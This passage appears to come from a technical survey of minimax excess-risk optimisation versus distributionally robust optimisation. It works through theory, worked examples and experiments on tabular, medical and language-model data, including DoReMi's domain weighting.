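For a fixed model, R_Q(w) is linear in Q, because the risk on a mixture of two populations is the weighted average of the two risks. The minimal risk is concave in Q, because a single model has to be used for the whole mixture. The excess risk is a linear function minus a concave one, so it is convex in Q. The adversary therefore has to maximise a convex function, which can have many separate local maxima.

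With m groups, the largest excess risk over all mixes of patients occurs at one of the groups, so it is enough to fit a reference model for each group. A neighbourhood of one distribution contains infinitely many distributions, each with its own minimal risk, and it is impossible to fit a reference model for every one.

Suppose a disease affects 20% of the recorded patients, and the model predicts the same probability w for everybody, under squared loss. If the weights are capped at b = 2, the true share q can be anything from 0 to 0.4. The risk, (1 − q)w² + q(1 − w)², is linear in q, but the excess risk, (w − q)², rises in both directions from q = w. If w = 0.15 and the adversary starts at q = 0.1 and changes q in small steps that increase the excess risk, it stops at q = 0 with an excess risk of 0.0225 and misses the higher value of 0.0625 at q = 0.4.

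MERO selects w = 0.2, with a largest excess risk of 0.04. DRO selects w = 0.4, because the outcome is noisiest when 40% of patients have the disease, and its excess risk is 0.16 if no patients have it. A noisy distribution in the neighbourhood can therefore determine DRO's choice, as a noisy group can when DRO is applied to a list of groups.

### A formula for capped weights

Subtracting the minimal risk is the same as maximising over a competing model w′, since −R_Q* is the largest value of −R_Q(w′). Agarwal and Zhang use this to swap the order of the two maximisations. For a fixed w′, the adversary only has to maximise the average of ℓ(w; z) − ℓ(w′; z), which is linear in Q. With weights capped at b, it puts the full weight b on the fraction 1/b of patients on whom w does worst compared with w′, and none on the rest. Adapting a result of Shapiro's for DRO, they write the largest excess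 as

max over w′ of min over η of { η + b E[(ℓ(w; z) − ℓ(w′; z) − η)₊] },

where z is drawn from P_0 and (x)₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The best η is the threshold that separates the worst 1/b of patients from the others.

In the example with w = 0.2 and w′ = 0.4, the loss difference is 0.28 for a patient with the disease and −0.12 for one without. The worst half of the population consists of all the patients with the disease (20% of the population) and some of those without it (30%), so the average difference over that half is 0.04, the largest excess found above.

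The competitor w′ = 0 also gives 0.04. The two local maxima over q have become two local maxima over w′, so the formula only moves the difficulty from distributions to models, but it removes the need for a separate reference for every Q.

Agarwal and Zhang note that similar formulas exist for the Cressie-Read family of f-divergences. In all of them, the weights can depend on the outcome as well as the features. Under covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the probability of disease given a patient's features stays the same, so the weights may depend only on the features. The adversary can then no longer single out patients with unlikely outcomes, and the simple solution fails.

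### Least squares under a Wasserstein shift

Nietert and Kuhn give the sharpest comparison of the two objectives over a neighbourhood, for linear regression. Let p now be the number of features and m the number of responses, so a model is an m × p matrix A that predicts the response vector Y from the feature vector X as AX. The learner sees a source distribution, and an adversary picks a target distribution within 2-Wasserstein distance ε of it. The excess risk at the target is the average of ‖(A − A_t)X‖² over the target distribution, where A_t is the best matrix for that distribution.

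They analyse ERM, DRO, MERO and their own method, spectral-norm regularisation (SNR). SNR minimises the source risk plus ε²‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which A can stretch a feature vector. With a single response, SNR is ordinary ridge regression.

How hard a problem is depends on its condition number,

κ = 1 + λ_max(AAᵀ + Σ_E / λ_min(Σ_X)).

Here A is the best matrix for the distribution, and Σ_E and Σ_X are the second-moment matrices of the residuals and the features. λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. As ε shrinks, the lowest worst-case excess that any method can guarantee approaches κε².

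For one feature and one response, κ = 1 + a² + σ²/s², where a is the best slope, σ² is the residual variance and s² is the mean square of the feature. The 1 comes from moving the responses. Adding tX to every response changes the best slope by t, and the mean squared shift and the resulting excess risk are both t²s². The other two terms come from moving the features. When a = σ = s = 1, κ is 3. If s falls to 0.1, κ rises to 102, because a small move of the features can then change the best slope a lot.

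For a fixed ε, Nietert and Kuhn find the largest target excess over all problems with condition number at most κ. The table leaves out constants and assumes κ ≥ 2.

| Method | Largest excess | With p = m = 100, κ = 3, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | unbounded | unbounded |
| DRO | (√min(p, m) κ + √(mκ)) ε² | 0.47 |
| MERO | κε² | 0.03 |
| SNR | κε² | 0.03 |

No method can beat the order κε². DRO is worse by a factor of order √min(p, m) + √(m/κ), about 16 in the example.

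A lemma shows that the best matrix for a distribution with condition number κ has an excess risk on any other distribution of at most 4κ times the squared distance between the two. Every distribution in the source's neighbourhood lies within 2ε of the target, so A_t, the best matrix for the target, has an excess risk of at most 16κε² on all of them. The MERO solution minimises the largest excess risk over that neighbourhood, which includes the target, so its excess risk on the target is also at most 16κε². This last step fails for DRO, which minimises the largest raw risk instead.

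ERM can fail even when κ is 1. Suppose ε = 1 and the target has one feature with standard deviation 0.5 and a response that is always zero, so the best slope is zero. The adversary multiplies the feature by 0.01 and sets the response equal to the feature's original value. The root-mean-square change is about 0.7, which is within the allowed ε. ERM then fits a slope of 100, which gives an excess risk of 2,500 at the target. If the adversary multiplies the feature by 0.001 instead, the excess rises to 250,000. In the first case, the SNR penalty reduces the slope from 100 to 0.0025.

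### How noise that cancels still misleads DRO

Independent noise in the responses can change the DRO solution, even though it adds the same constant to the risk of every model. Nietert and Kuhn's simulations use a problem in which this happens. It has m features and m responses, say m = 200. In the target, the first response equals the first feature exactly, and every other response equals its own feature plus independent noise of variance 1. The best matrix is the identity and κ is 3. The adversary only divides the first feature by m^(1/4) (here 3.76), which is well within its budget of ε = 1.

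The table shows what each method does when given the exact source distribution and the correct ε. The entries follow from the dual formulas in the paper.

| Method | First coefficient | Other coefficients | Excess at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.76 | 1.00 | 7.6 |
| DRO | 3.76 | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| DRO, if the responses had no noise | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| MERO | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| SNR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

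DRO keeps the first coefficient at 3.76, the value the source data suggest. Squared error rises fastest where errors are already large, and the 199 noisy responses have large errors under every model. At ε = 1, a further unit of squared shift applied to them adds about 21 to the risk. The same unit applied to the first response adds only 1 + 3.76², about 15, because that response has no error at the source. The adversary therefore shifts the noisy responses instead of exploiting the steep coefficient, so lowering that coefficient would not reduce the worst-case risk. Without the noise, the adversary would increase the risk most by exploiting the steep coefficient, and DRO would cut it to 0.28.

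MERO's adversary gains nothing from errors that the best model would also make, so its best target is a coefficient of 3.76. Any value of the model's coefficient between about −0.6 and 1.34 minimises the largest excess risk, and Nietert and Kuhn choose the one with the lowest source risk.

SNR's near-perfect result is partly due to the example, in which all the correct coefficients are equal. The spectral norm penalises only the largest stretch, so SNR lowers the steep first coefficient to the level of the others. It would do so even if that coefficient's correct value were larger.

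DRO's weakness also depends on noise in many independent directions. The effective rank of the residuals is their total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. It is 199 in the example, but would be 1 if all the responses shared a single source of noise. Nietert and Kuhn prove that DRO reaches the optimal order κε² whenever the effective rank is bounded, which covers every problem with only a few responses. This weakness therefore matters little for a hospital that predicts one outcome by least squares.

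Small shifts also cause little excess risk. If ε² ≤ λ_min(Σ_X)/16 at the target, all four methods have an excess risk of order κε². In the example, this condition is ε ≤ 0.25.

### The supplied radius

All three robust methods need a value for the radius ε, which a hospital would have to guess. Nietert and Kuhn tested the effect of this guess on samples of 10m² records, averaging over ten runs. With the correct ε and up to 200 features and responses, DRO's excess risk grew like the square root of the dimension, while the excess risks of MERO and SNR did not grow.

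They then fixed the true shift at 1 and gave the methods radii from 0.1 to 20. With very small radii, all three behaved like ERM. SNR did best for radii below the true shift and MERO for most larger ones. At the top of the range, ERM outperformed all three.

SNR has a closed form in this problem. When the source distribution is known exactly, SNR's excess risk is 5.3 at a radius of 0.1, practically zero at 0.5, 2.5 at 5 and 89 at 20, compared with 7.6 for ERM. At a radius of 20, the penalty shrinks all 200 coefficients to a third of their correct size. Overestimating the shift sevenfold is enough to make SNR worse than ERM, which has no protection against shift.

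MERO also takes more computation. Its adversary maximises a convex function, yet the problem can, surprisingly, be solved exactly: Nietert and Kuhn turn it into a convex problem in A and one extra variable. Their implementation took 800 steps, each with an eigenvalue decomposition, whereas SNR took 60 steps, each with a singular value decomposition. For least squares, the most useful practical result of the excess-risk analysis may therefore be a simple penalty that doesn't require computing an excess risk. The best argument for MERO's extra computation is that it performed better when the radius was overestimated, though that result comes from one synthetic problem.

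### When ERM is already optimal

For some losses, ERM also minimises the largest excess risk over the neighbourhood. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025) prove this for Wasserstein neighbourhoods of any radius when the loss is a convex quadratic in the decision and the data together. The simplest case is guessing a mean under squared loss. The excess risk of a guess w under Q is (w − μ_Q)², where μ_Q is the mean of Q. Distributions within distance ε of P_0 can have any mean within ε of the mean of P_0, so the best guess is the midpoint of that range, which is the mean of P_0.

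The theorem does not cover linear regression, despite the apparent similarity, because the model parameter a multiplies the features x. The squared error (ax − y)² therefore contains the term a²x², which is of fourth order in a and x together, so ERM can perform arbitrarily badly.

For other smooth losses, Fiechtner and Blanchet show that ERM agrees with the excess-risk solution to first order in the radius. In least squares, a shift has no first-order effect on the excess, so the comparison depends on the ε² term. A later version of their paper derives an ε² term for the general case, and Nietert and Kuhn note that its coefficient reduces to κ in their setting.

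The largest excess is harder to compute when the loss has kinks. It is still easy to compute in the newsvendor problem, where the loss is the larger of two linear functions, one for unsold papers and one for missed sales. With many linear pieces and several uncertain quantities, Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that computing it is NP-hard, so they propose a convex relaxation. Cho and Yang studied a Wasserstein regret objective in 2024. Nietert and Kuhn note that none of this earlier work established how the different estimators compare in worst-case excess.

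Ex-post regret, which compares a decision with the best one for each outcome, can be more tractable. For linear costs and a neighbourhood based on the average size of the changes, *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) shows that the largest expected regret equals the expected regret under P_0 plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the radius and draws the decision towards the centre of the feasible set.

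### Repeated decisions

ERM loses its optimality even for quadratic costs once there are several decisions in a row. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal LQR with Common Stage-Law Ambiguity*, study a system with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and random disturbances that all follow the same unknown distribution. The benchmark is a controller that knows this distribution but not the future disturbances. Past disturbances carry information about the unknown mean, and a controller that trusts its original estimate ignores it. Among policies that are linear in past disturbances, apart from a constant, the one with the smallest worst-case regret takes the usual action plus a correction proportional to

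average of past disturbances − original estimate of the mean.

They tested it on the sale of one million shares, priced at $100 each, over 20 periods, with uncertainty about the trend and volatility of the price. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Cost under the estimated distribution | Largest cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimate | 0.11 | 0.26 | 1.39 |
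| DRO | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.54 |
| Regret-based | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

In this test the first two policies follow fixed selling schedules, while the regret-based policy learns the trend and holds on to shares when the price is rising. It cost less than DRO at about 61% of the points on a grid of trends and volatilities. Its largest cost is $0.37 million higher than DRO's. Fiechtner and Blanchet describe this increase as comparatively modest, and it is small next to the $1.10 million reduction in regret. But the largest cost is four times DRO's, so a trader who must stay within a fixed loss limit would prefer DRO, for the same reason as a hospital under a fixed ceiling on risk.

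### Uncertain rewards

A neighbourhood can also surround an estimated objective. Developers often fine-tune language models on the scores of a reward model trained to predict human preferences. If they optimise the scores for too long, the language model starts to produce responses that score well but people do not prefer. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let an adversary change the rewards of the possible responses to a prompt by a total of at most δ. They minimise the largest shortfall from the policy that would be best under the changed rewards.

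If π_i is the probability of response i and r_i its estimated reward, the largest shortfall is

δ + max over i of (r_i − δπ_i) − Σ π_i r_i.

The adversary adds its whole budget to one response, favouring those with a high reward and a low probability. For two responses with rewards 1.0 and 0.6, and δ = 1, the regret-based solution gives the better response a probability of 0.7. DRO, which maximises the lowest expected reward, gives each response 0.5, ignoring the difference in their rewards. As δ grows, the regret-based solution also approaches equal probabilities, but more gradually.

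A language model has too many possible responses for this formula to be computed exactly, so Wang and colleagues approximate the maximum from sampled responses and add the result to the reward as a bonus. They evaluated the trained models with a separate "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgement. The highest gold reward during training was 1.43 for their method, 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, which are both standard training methods, and 0.79 for DRO. DRO, which protects against the worst raw reward, thus gave a poorer model than the two methods with no explicit protection, although the comparison covers a single benchmark and an approximate version of the objective.

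## Experiments on tabular and medical data

### Linear classifiers with known label noise

Zhang and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on six synthetic groups that differ mainly in label noise. Each record has 1,000 random features, and a linear rule gives its correct label. The rule varies slightly between groups, so any two groups' rules disagree on about 9% of records. The researchers then flipped labels at random, with a probability of 5% in group 1, 10% in group 2, and so on up to 30% in group 6.

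The other dataset, Adult, contains census records of 48,842 people. The task is to predict from 103 features whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. The six groups are the combinations of race (black, white or other) and sex. All the models are linear and use the logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes.

Algorithm 1 was much faster than Agarwal and Zhang's game, which refits the model in every round.

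| Dataset | Largest excess to reach | Algorithm 1 | Refitting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.05 | 255.0 s | 1,470.5 s |
| Adult | 0.03 | 20.4 s | 141.6 s |

The Adult figure measures only optimisation. The algorithm drew records with replacement from the same stored data that defined the risk. The smallest group has only 728 people, so 10,000 rounds used each of their records about 14 times. An excess of 0.03 on these records doesn't guarantee a similar excess on new people.

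Zhang and colleagues also compared Algorithm 1 with their multi-stage method. They set the multi-stage method's step sizes for 20,000 rounds on the synthetic data and 2,000 on Adult, then ran its last stage beyond those limits. The multi-stage method's largest excess risk fell quickly at first, then stalled or rose slightly, while Algorithm 1 kept improving and overtook it. The comparison favours the multi-stage method early on because it omits the rounds spent on the first two stages.

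### Which groups each objective helped

On the synthetic data, group DRO had lower risk in groups 5 and 6, the two noisiest, and MERO did better in the other four. On Adult, group DRO was slightly better in three groups with high risk. Zhang and colleagues show these results only as curves, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are.

The synthetic pattern is what we would expect from the noise levels. The lowest logistic loss any model can achieve is 0.61 in group 6 but only 0.20 in group 1, so group DRO's adversary is likely to concentrate on group 6.

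The reason group 5 also benefited is less obvious, but it is probably the model's confidence. The label given by the rule is correct 95% of the time in group 1, 75% in group 5 and 70% in group 6. A linear score cannot distinguish records by group, so the shared model has one level of confidence for all of them. A level chosen for group 6 also suits group 5 but is too low for group 1. Part of MERO's gain in the cleaner groups may therefore come from more confident probabilities rather than fewer wrong labels.

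When plotted against running time, the risks fall faster under group DRO than under MERO, because MERO also has to train auxiliary models. Zhang and colleagues give no ratio for this extra computation. The final pattern of risks across groups was the same when they compared the methods by running time, although group DRO's risks rose slightly towards the end because its fixed step size did not suit the longer run.

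### Unequal budgets

For the unequal-budget experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the synthetic groups between 5,000 and 30,000 records each, with the fewest for the noisiest group. Algorithm 2, which multiplies each group's excess by a factor that grows with its budget, reduced the largest weighted excess to 0.12 in 20.3 seconds. The refitting game took 78.5 seconds. The factor is 2.4 for the largest group and 1 for the smallest, so the true excess is at most 0.05 in the largest group and 0.12 in the smallest.

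They also compared Algorithm 2 with Algorithm 1, which had to stop after 5,000 rounds. The two had nearly the same final risk in the smallest group. Algorithm 2 did better in the other five groups, and its advantage grew with the budget. Algorithm 2 used far more records, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of extra data from the effect of the factors.

In theory, the factors can harm small groups when no single model suits every group. These experiments showed little of that harm, probably because the groups' rules are so similar. A small group with clean labels and a rather different rule would have been a harder test.

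On Adult, the budgets ranged from 364 to 26,656 records. Each record was used once, and another 364 per group were held back for testing. The per-group results were similar to those on the synthetic data. Zhang and colleagues left Adult out of the timing comparison because they could not estimate the minimal risks accurately from so few records.

### Patients with different medical tests

Konti and colleagues compared methods on the three medical datasets for which they estimated references. The groups in all three arose from how the data were collected.

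- **NHANES** has three groups of adults. One answered only a questionnaire, another also had body measurements, and the largest had blood pressure and blood tests as well. The task is to predict cardiovascular disease, which 10.5% of them have.
- **Fed-Heart** has one group for each of its four hospitals, which each recorded 8 to 10 of the 13 clinical features. The task is to predict heart disease, which 55.3% of the patients have.
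- **EMBED** has 128,680 breast-exam records from 22,997 patients. The task is to predict breast density in four classes. The six groups have different imaging views, and their sizes range from 65 records to 73,040.

Konti and colleagues give each group its own encoder, a small network that converts the group's features into 64 numbers. A single prediction head, shared by all groups, predicts the outcome from those numbers. They prove that sharing a head does not by itself make the groups learn from each other, since the encoders can place each group in a separate region where a flexible head treats it differently. They therefore add an anchor for each outcome, a Gaussian distribution over the 64 numbers. One extra loss pulls patients with the same outcome towards the same anchor, and another keeps the anchors distinguishable. The group weights depend on the excess over the estimated references,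 plus the loss for distance from the anchors.

The baselines include separate models for each group and models that use only the features every group has. Three others handle missing tests with mixtures of experts, which are networks that combine several specialised parts. Reweigh gives rare groups more weight, Flex-MoE has a dedicated expert for each combination of tests, and REMIND uses group DRO. Each cell below gives the highest group cross-entropy loss, the largest excess over the references, and the lowest group accuracy, averaged over ten training runs, each with five folds on Fed-Heart.

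| Method | NHANES | Fed-Heart | EMBED |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, common features | 0.551 / 0.295 / 65.0% | 0.628 / 0.518 / 64.4% | not possible |
| Group DRO, common features | 0.523 / 0.262 / 66.5% | 0.619 / 0.452 / 65.9% | not possible |
| Separate models | 0.596 / 0.317 / 60.8% | 0.572 / 0.257 / 74.8% | 1.287 / 0.390 / 41.4% |
| Reweigh | 0.606 / 0.327 / 62.1% | 0.562 / 0.210 / 75.7% | 3.685 / 2.982 / 64.5% |
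| Flex-MoE | 0.597 / 0.318 / 62.0% | 0.591 / 0.415 / 76.1% | 2.442 / 1.740 / 61.4% |
| REMIND | 0.561 / 0.282 / 65.2% | 0.570 / 0.238 / 75.5% | 3.042 / 2.339 / 64.2% |
| Konti and colleagues | 0.548 / 0.280 / 65.7% | 0.561 / 0.206 / 74.4% | 1.052 / 0.240 / 62.2% |

The new method had the lowest worst-group loss and excess on Fed-Heart and EMBED, though never the best accuracy. On NHANES, plain group DRO on the ten questionnaire features beat the new method on all three measures, including excess, which the new method was designed to minimise. Konti and colleagues conclude that these features, which all groups share, contain most of the information about the outcome. A model restricted to them can also use a single encoder trained on everyone, instead of one for each group.

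The large gap on EMBED mostly reflects how confident the predictions were. Assigning each of the four classes a probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, so Reweigh's 3.685 is far worse than guessing. Yet Reweigh's accuracy was at least 64.5% in every group, higher than the new method's worst-group accuracy, so its wrong predictions must have been extremely confident. The paper's headline reductions of 79% in worst-group loss and 95% in excess are also relative to Reweigh, in a version of EMBED where no two groups share a view.

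The NHANES losses should also be read with caution, because a model that gave everyone a 10.5% chance of disease would have a cross-entropy of about 0.34 over the whole sample, well below the 0.52 to 0.61 in the table. The likely reason is that every method gave the rarer outcome more weight during training, which pushes the predicted probabilities of disease far above their true level. This weighting can be sensible when missing a disease is worse than a false alarm. But the references measure ordinary cross-entropy, so much of the reported excess of around 0.28 probably comes from the weighting.

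### The effect of the objective alone

The new method differs from the baselines in both its objective and its architecture. To separate the effects of the two, Konti and colleagues trained the same encoders and head without anchors, once on the raw objective and once on the excess objective. The cells have the same format as before.

| Dataset | Raw objective (group DRO) | Excess objective |
|---|---|---|
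| NHANES | 0.547 / 0.275 / 65.8% | 0.541 / 0.264 / 64.3% |
| Fed-Heart | 0.589 / 0.197 / 75.0% | 0.558 / 0.276 / 74.5% |
| EMBED | 1.049 / 0.177 / 63.8% | 1.057 / 0.165 / 65.5% |

Subtracting the references made little difference on NHANES and EMBED. On EMBED, moving from ERM to group DRO cut the largest excess from 2.587 to 0.177, and the excess objective lowered it only slightly further, to 0.165. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from protecting the worst group, whichever way "worst" was defined. The anchors then raised the largest excess to 0.240 on EMBED and from 0.264 to 0.280 on NHANES. They lowered it only on Fed-Heart, from 0.276 to 0.206.

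The Fed-Heart row is odd because each objective did better on the measure that the other one targets. Konti and colleagues attribute this to unreliable references for the small hospitals. That can't be the whole explanation, since the reported excess uses the same references as the training. Even if those references are wrong, training on the excess-risk objective should lower the excess measured against them.

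Two details of the experiment may have contributed. For every variant, the researchers chose the step size of the group weights by the worst-group raw loss on validation patients, so they tuned even the excess objective for raw loss. The adversary also uses losses on training patients, whereas the reported excess comes from test patients. Training and test losses can differ a lot at a hospital with 123 patients, whose data a network can partly memorise.

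In another NHANES experiment, Konti and colleagues gave the three groups completely separate features, chosen to make the references differ more (0.323, 0.251 and 0.285). This is the only real dataset on which their full method had the lowest excess of all the variants, at 0.278. One of the two group DRO variants was next, at 0.284. They did not test the differences between variants for significance, and a gap of 0.006 is weak evidence. The raw objective again had the lower worst-group loss, at 0.585 against 0.608 without anchors.

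### Synthetic patients with known minimal risks

The excess objective has a clearer advantage in Konti and colleagues' synthetic data, where each group's lowest possible loss is known from the true distribution. As in the earlier example, the largest group has very noisy tests and the smallest has precise ones. The table gives the largest excess over the true minimum, averaged over six runs.

| Tests | Smallest group | Separate models | Group DRO | Excess objective | Excess objective with anchors |
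|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some shared | 100 patients | 0.435 | 0.508 | 0.387 | 0.355 |
| Some shared | 30 patients | 0.831 | 0.672 | 0.653 | 0.637 |
| None shared | 100 patients | 0.124 | 0.270 | 0.124 | 0.116 |
| None shared | 30 patients | 0.196 | 0.460 | 0.195 | 0.210 |

When the groups share no tests, the excess objective more than halves group DRO's largest excess. The gain is smaller when the groups share some tests and the smallest group has 100 patients. It is also less certain, because results vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for group DRO and 0.09 for the excess objective.

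The two objectives hardly differ in the second row. The largest group there has 20,000 patients and the smallest has only 30, so the smallest has both the highest loss and the largest excess risk, and both adversaries give it the most weight.

These conditions favour MERO. Konti and colleagues chose the noise levels before training any model so that the minimal losses would differ by almost 0.9, while the NHANES references differ by at most 0.07. Where the groups share no tests, the excess objective removes the harm that group DRO does to the smallest group, but it only matches separate models, so that group gains nothing from sharing a model.

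### How far to trust a reported excess

On real data, every reported excess risk is a measured loss minus an estimated reference loss. The reference cancels when two methods are compared on the same group. But the largest excess over several groups depends on the references, because they affect which group has the largest excess.

On Fed-Heart, the hospital with the largest excess is nearly always Switzerland. Under the full method, the lowest loss of any hospital is about 0.281. Subtracting Switzerland's reference of 0.076 gives 0.205, almost exactly the reported largest excess of 0.206. The same calculation reproduces the figures for separate models, Reweigh, REMIND and both variants without anchors. The Fed-Heart column therefore mostly compares methods by their loss at one hospital, which has 123 patients and the lowest loss of the four.

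Switzerland's reference is so low because its margin is large. With the raw estimate of 0.238, its excess would be about 0.04 instead of 0.21. The raw estimate for the VA hospital is 0.567, but the full method's loss is at most 0.561 at every hospital, so the method's excess at VA would be negative, which is impossible for a true excess risk. Without the margins, the errors in the estimates are therefore about as large as the excesses.

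The problem was worse when each hospital had a separate set of features, which left Switzerland with a reference of only 0.027. The full method's largest excess was then 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the baselines. Konti and colleagues think the unreliable references probably contributed, along with the anchors.

### Other models and larger numbers of hospitals

Mo and colleagues applied the excess-risk objective to kidney transplant data from hundreds of centres. They set each centre's reference to the lowest average loss on its own training records, which tends to be too low for small centres. For example, in a linear regression with 20 coefficients, even the best possible model for a centre with 100 patients would appear to have an excess risk of about a fifth of the noise variance. With 1,000 patients, the apparent excess would be about a fiftieth of the noise variance.

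Random forests are a common alternative to linear models and neural networks for tabular data. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the patients into small sets, called leaves, and predicts one value per leaf. Freni and colleagues grow the trees in the usual way, then recompute the leaf values to minimise the largest risk across the groups. For squared loss, this problem is convex with either raw or excess risk, so standard solvers can handle it.

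A leaf may contain no patients from the worst group. Changing its value then doesn't affect the objective unless the change makes another group the worst, so many values are equally good. Freni and colleagues start the solver from the ordinary forest's values, which keeps the values of such leaves close to the ordinary forest's.

A simulation with three groups compared methods by the squared distance between their predictions and the function with the lowest possible worst-group squared error. Over 100 runs, this distance averaged 2.25 for an adjusted forest trained on raw risk, 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 11.88 for a neural network trained with group DRO. The adjusted forest and the neural network had the same raw-risk objective, so the large difference between them came from the model type and training method.

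## Reference models in neural-network and language-model training

Neural networks create three difficulties for MERO. Their risks are not convex in the parameters, so the convergence guarantees for mirror descent do not cover them. Fitting a separate reference model to each of the m groups can require m full training runs. A large network can also memorise its training data, which makes training losses nearly useless for comparing groups.

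### Networks that memorise their training data

MERO on the training data becomes group DRO when a network can bring every group's training loss close to zero, because training excess and training risk then nearly coincide. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) shows that group DRO then loses its effect, because a model with no loss on any record minimises both the average loss and the worst-group loss, whatever the group weights.

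They tested three tasks in which a misleading feature usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a water bird on land. In CelebA, the portrait collection from the earlier tests, blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives the test accuracy on the worst group.

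| Dataset | ERM, standard training | Group DRO, standard training | ERM, early stopping | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

After standard training, every model correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in each group. The models therefore failed on new data because of memorisation, which generalised well for common groups and badly for rare ones. Waterbirds is a partial exception, perhaps because the weights influenced which of many perfect fits the network reached.

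Stopping training early keeps the network from fitting all the training data, so it has to trade one group's loss against another's. ERM then leaves the rare groups with high loss, which group DRO reduces. A much stronger penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI.

Held-out references alone do not solve the problem. Suppose two groups have held-out references of 0.1 and 0.5, and the shared network has memorised the training data from both, so its training loss is zero. Its apparent excesses are then −0.1 and −0.5, and the adversary gives group 1 more weight regardless of how the network performs on new patients. Computing the shared network's losses on held-out patients as well would correct the group weights. But these weights act through the training gradients, which vanish once the network has memorised the data, so some regularisation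 is still necessary.

Sagawa and colleagues also add C/√n_i to the training loss of a group with n_i examples, to allow for the larger gap between training and test loss in small groups. This is equivalent to subtracting a reference of −C/√n_i, so it corrects for memorisation, not noise. A hospital could correct for both by adding this term and subtracting a held-out reference. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. C needs tuning, because too large a value favours small groups at the expense of large ones.

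### One reference model for every group

A cheap substitute for m reference models is a single model v, trained on the pooled data, that supplies every group's reference:

min over w in W of max over i of [R_i(w) − R_i(v)].

Using a single pooled model v to estimate every group's reference risk takes one extra training run, whatever the number of groups. Each reference is too high by v's own excess risk in that group. The error therefore falls in exactly the groups that v serves badly, and subtracting the references hides the disadvantage that the objective should correct.

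The problem is worst when v comes from the same class as w. Choosing w = v makes every difference zero, so the solution is at least as good as v in every group. But if v minimises Σ p_i R_i(w) with every share p_i positive, no model can improve on v in one group without doing worse in another. The solution must then have the same risk as v in every group, so the robust objective reduces to ordinary ERM.

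In the coin example with w between 0 and 1, suppose group 1 supplies 90% of the pooled records. ERM gives v = 0.14.

| References | Group 1 | Group 2 | Solution | Weight on group 2 | Excess, group 1 | Excess, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risks | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Shared model v = 0.14 | 0.0016 | 0.3796 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.13 |
| Shared model v = 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

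With v = 0.14, the adversary's weights equal the groups' shares of the pooled data. The third row uses a barely trained reference that performs very poorly on group 2. Any sensible guess beats that reference by a wide margin, so group 2 appears well served and gets no weight.

Only differences between the reference errors matter, so a shared reference works well if its excess risk is about the same in every group. When group sizes are very unequal, there is no reason to expect this of a model trained on the pooled data.

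### Baselines for topics in language modelling

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to use the subtraction in language modelling. It kept a separate reference for each group, but one that took very little compute. A language model assigns probabilities to text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. Because some kinds of text are inherently less predictable than others, the paper subtracted an estimate of each topic's entropy, which is the lowest loss any model could reach on that topic.

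Oren and colleagues sorted sentences into ten topics with a clustering algorithm and fitted a bigram model to each topic. A bigram model predicts each word from the previous word alone, so its loss is well above the true entropy. They note that this doesn't matter if the gap is the same for every topic. They also capped each topic's weight at a multiple of its share of the training data, much like the capped weights in a neighbourhood of one distribution.

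The training data mixed restaurant reviews with news, and the test data were all reviews. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word) of 32. Ordinary training on 10% reviews and 90% news gave a perplexity of 43, which the robust method reduced by 5.5 points. Without the baselines, the method concentrated almost entirely on the news, which has higher entropy, and did worse on reviews as their share of the training data fell.

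This supports subtracting the bigram baselines, but the test covered only reviews. Baselines that were too high for news would also have shifted weight to reviews, and that would have looked like a success in this test.

### DoReMi's data proportions

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses excess loss in a three-step method for choosing how much text from each source, or domain, to include in pretraining data. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model.

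1. Train a small reference model on some initial mixture of the domains.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO on the excess loss over the reference, and average the domain weights over all training steps.
3. Discard the proxy and train the large model in the ordinary way on data sampled in proportion to the averaged weights.

Step 2 samples the domains equally in each batch and updates the weights with the usual exponential rule. It computes the excess for each token (a word or part of one) and replaces negative values with zero. It also mixes a small equal weight for every domain into the weights.

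Xie and colleagues used two models with 280 million parameters to set the training-data proportions for a model with 8 billion. Training the two small models added 8% to the computation. On The Pile, a collection of 22 domains, the share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 11% to 0.4%. Compared with a model trained on the default mixture, the large model had lower loss in all 22 domains, including those that supplied less data. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

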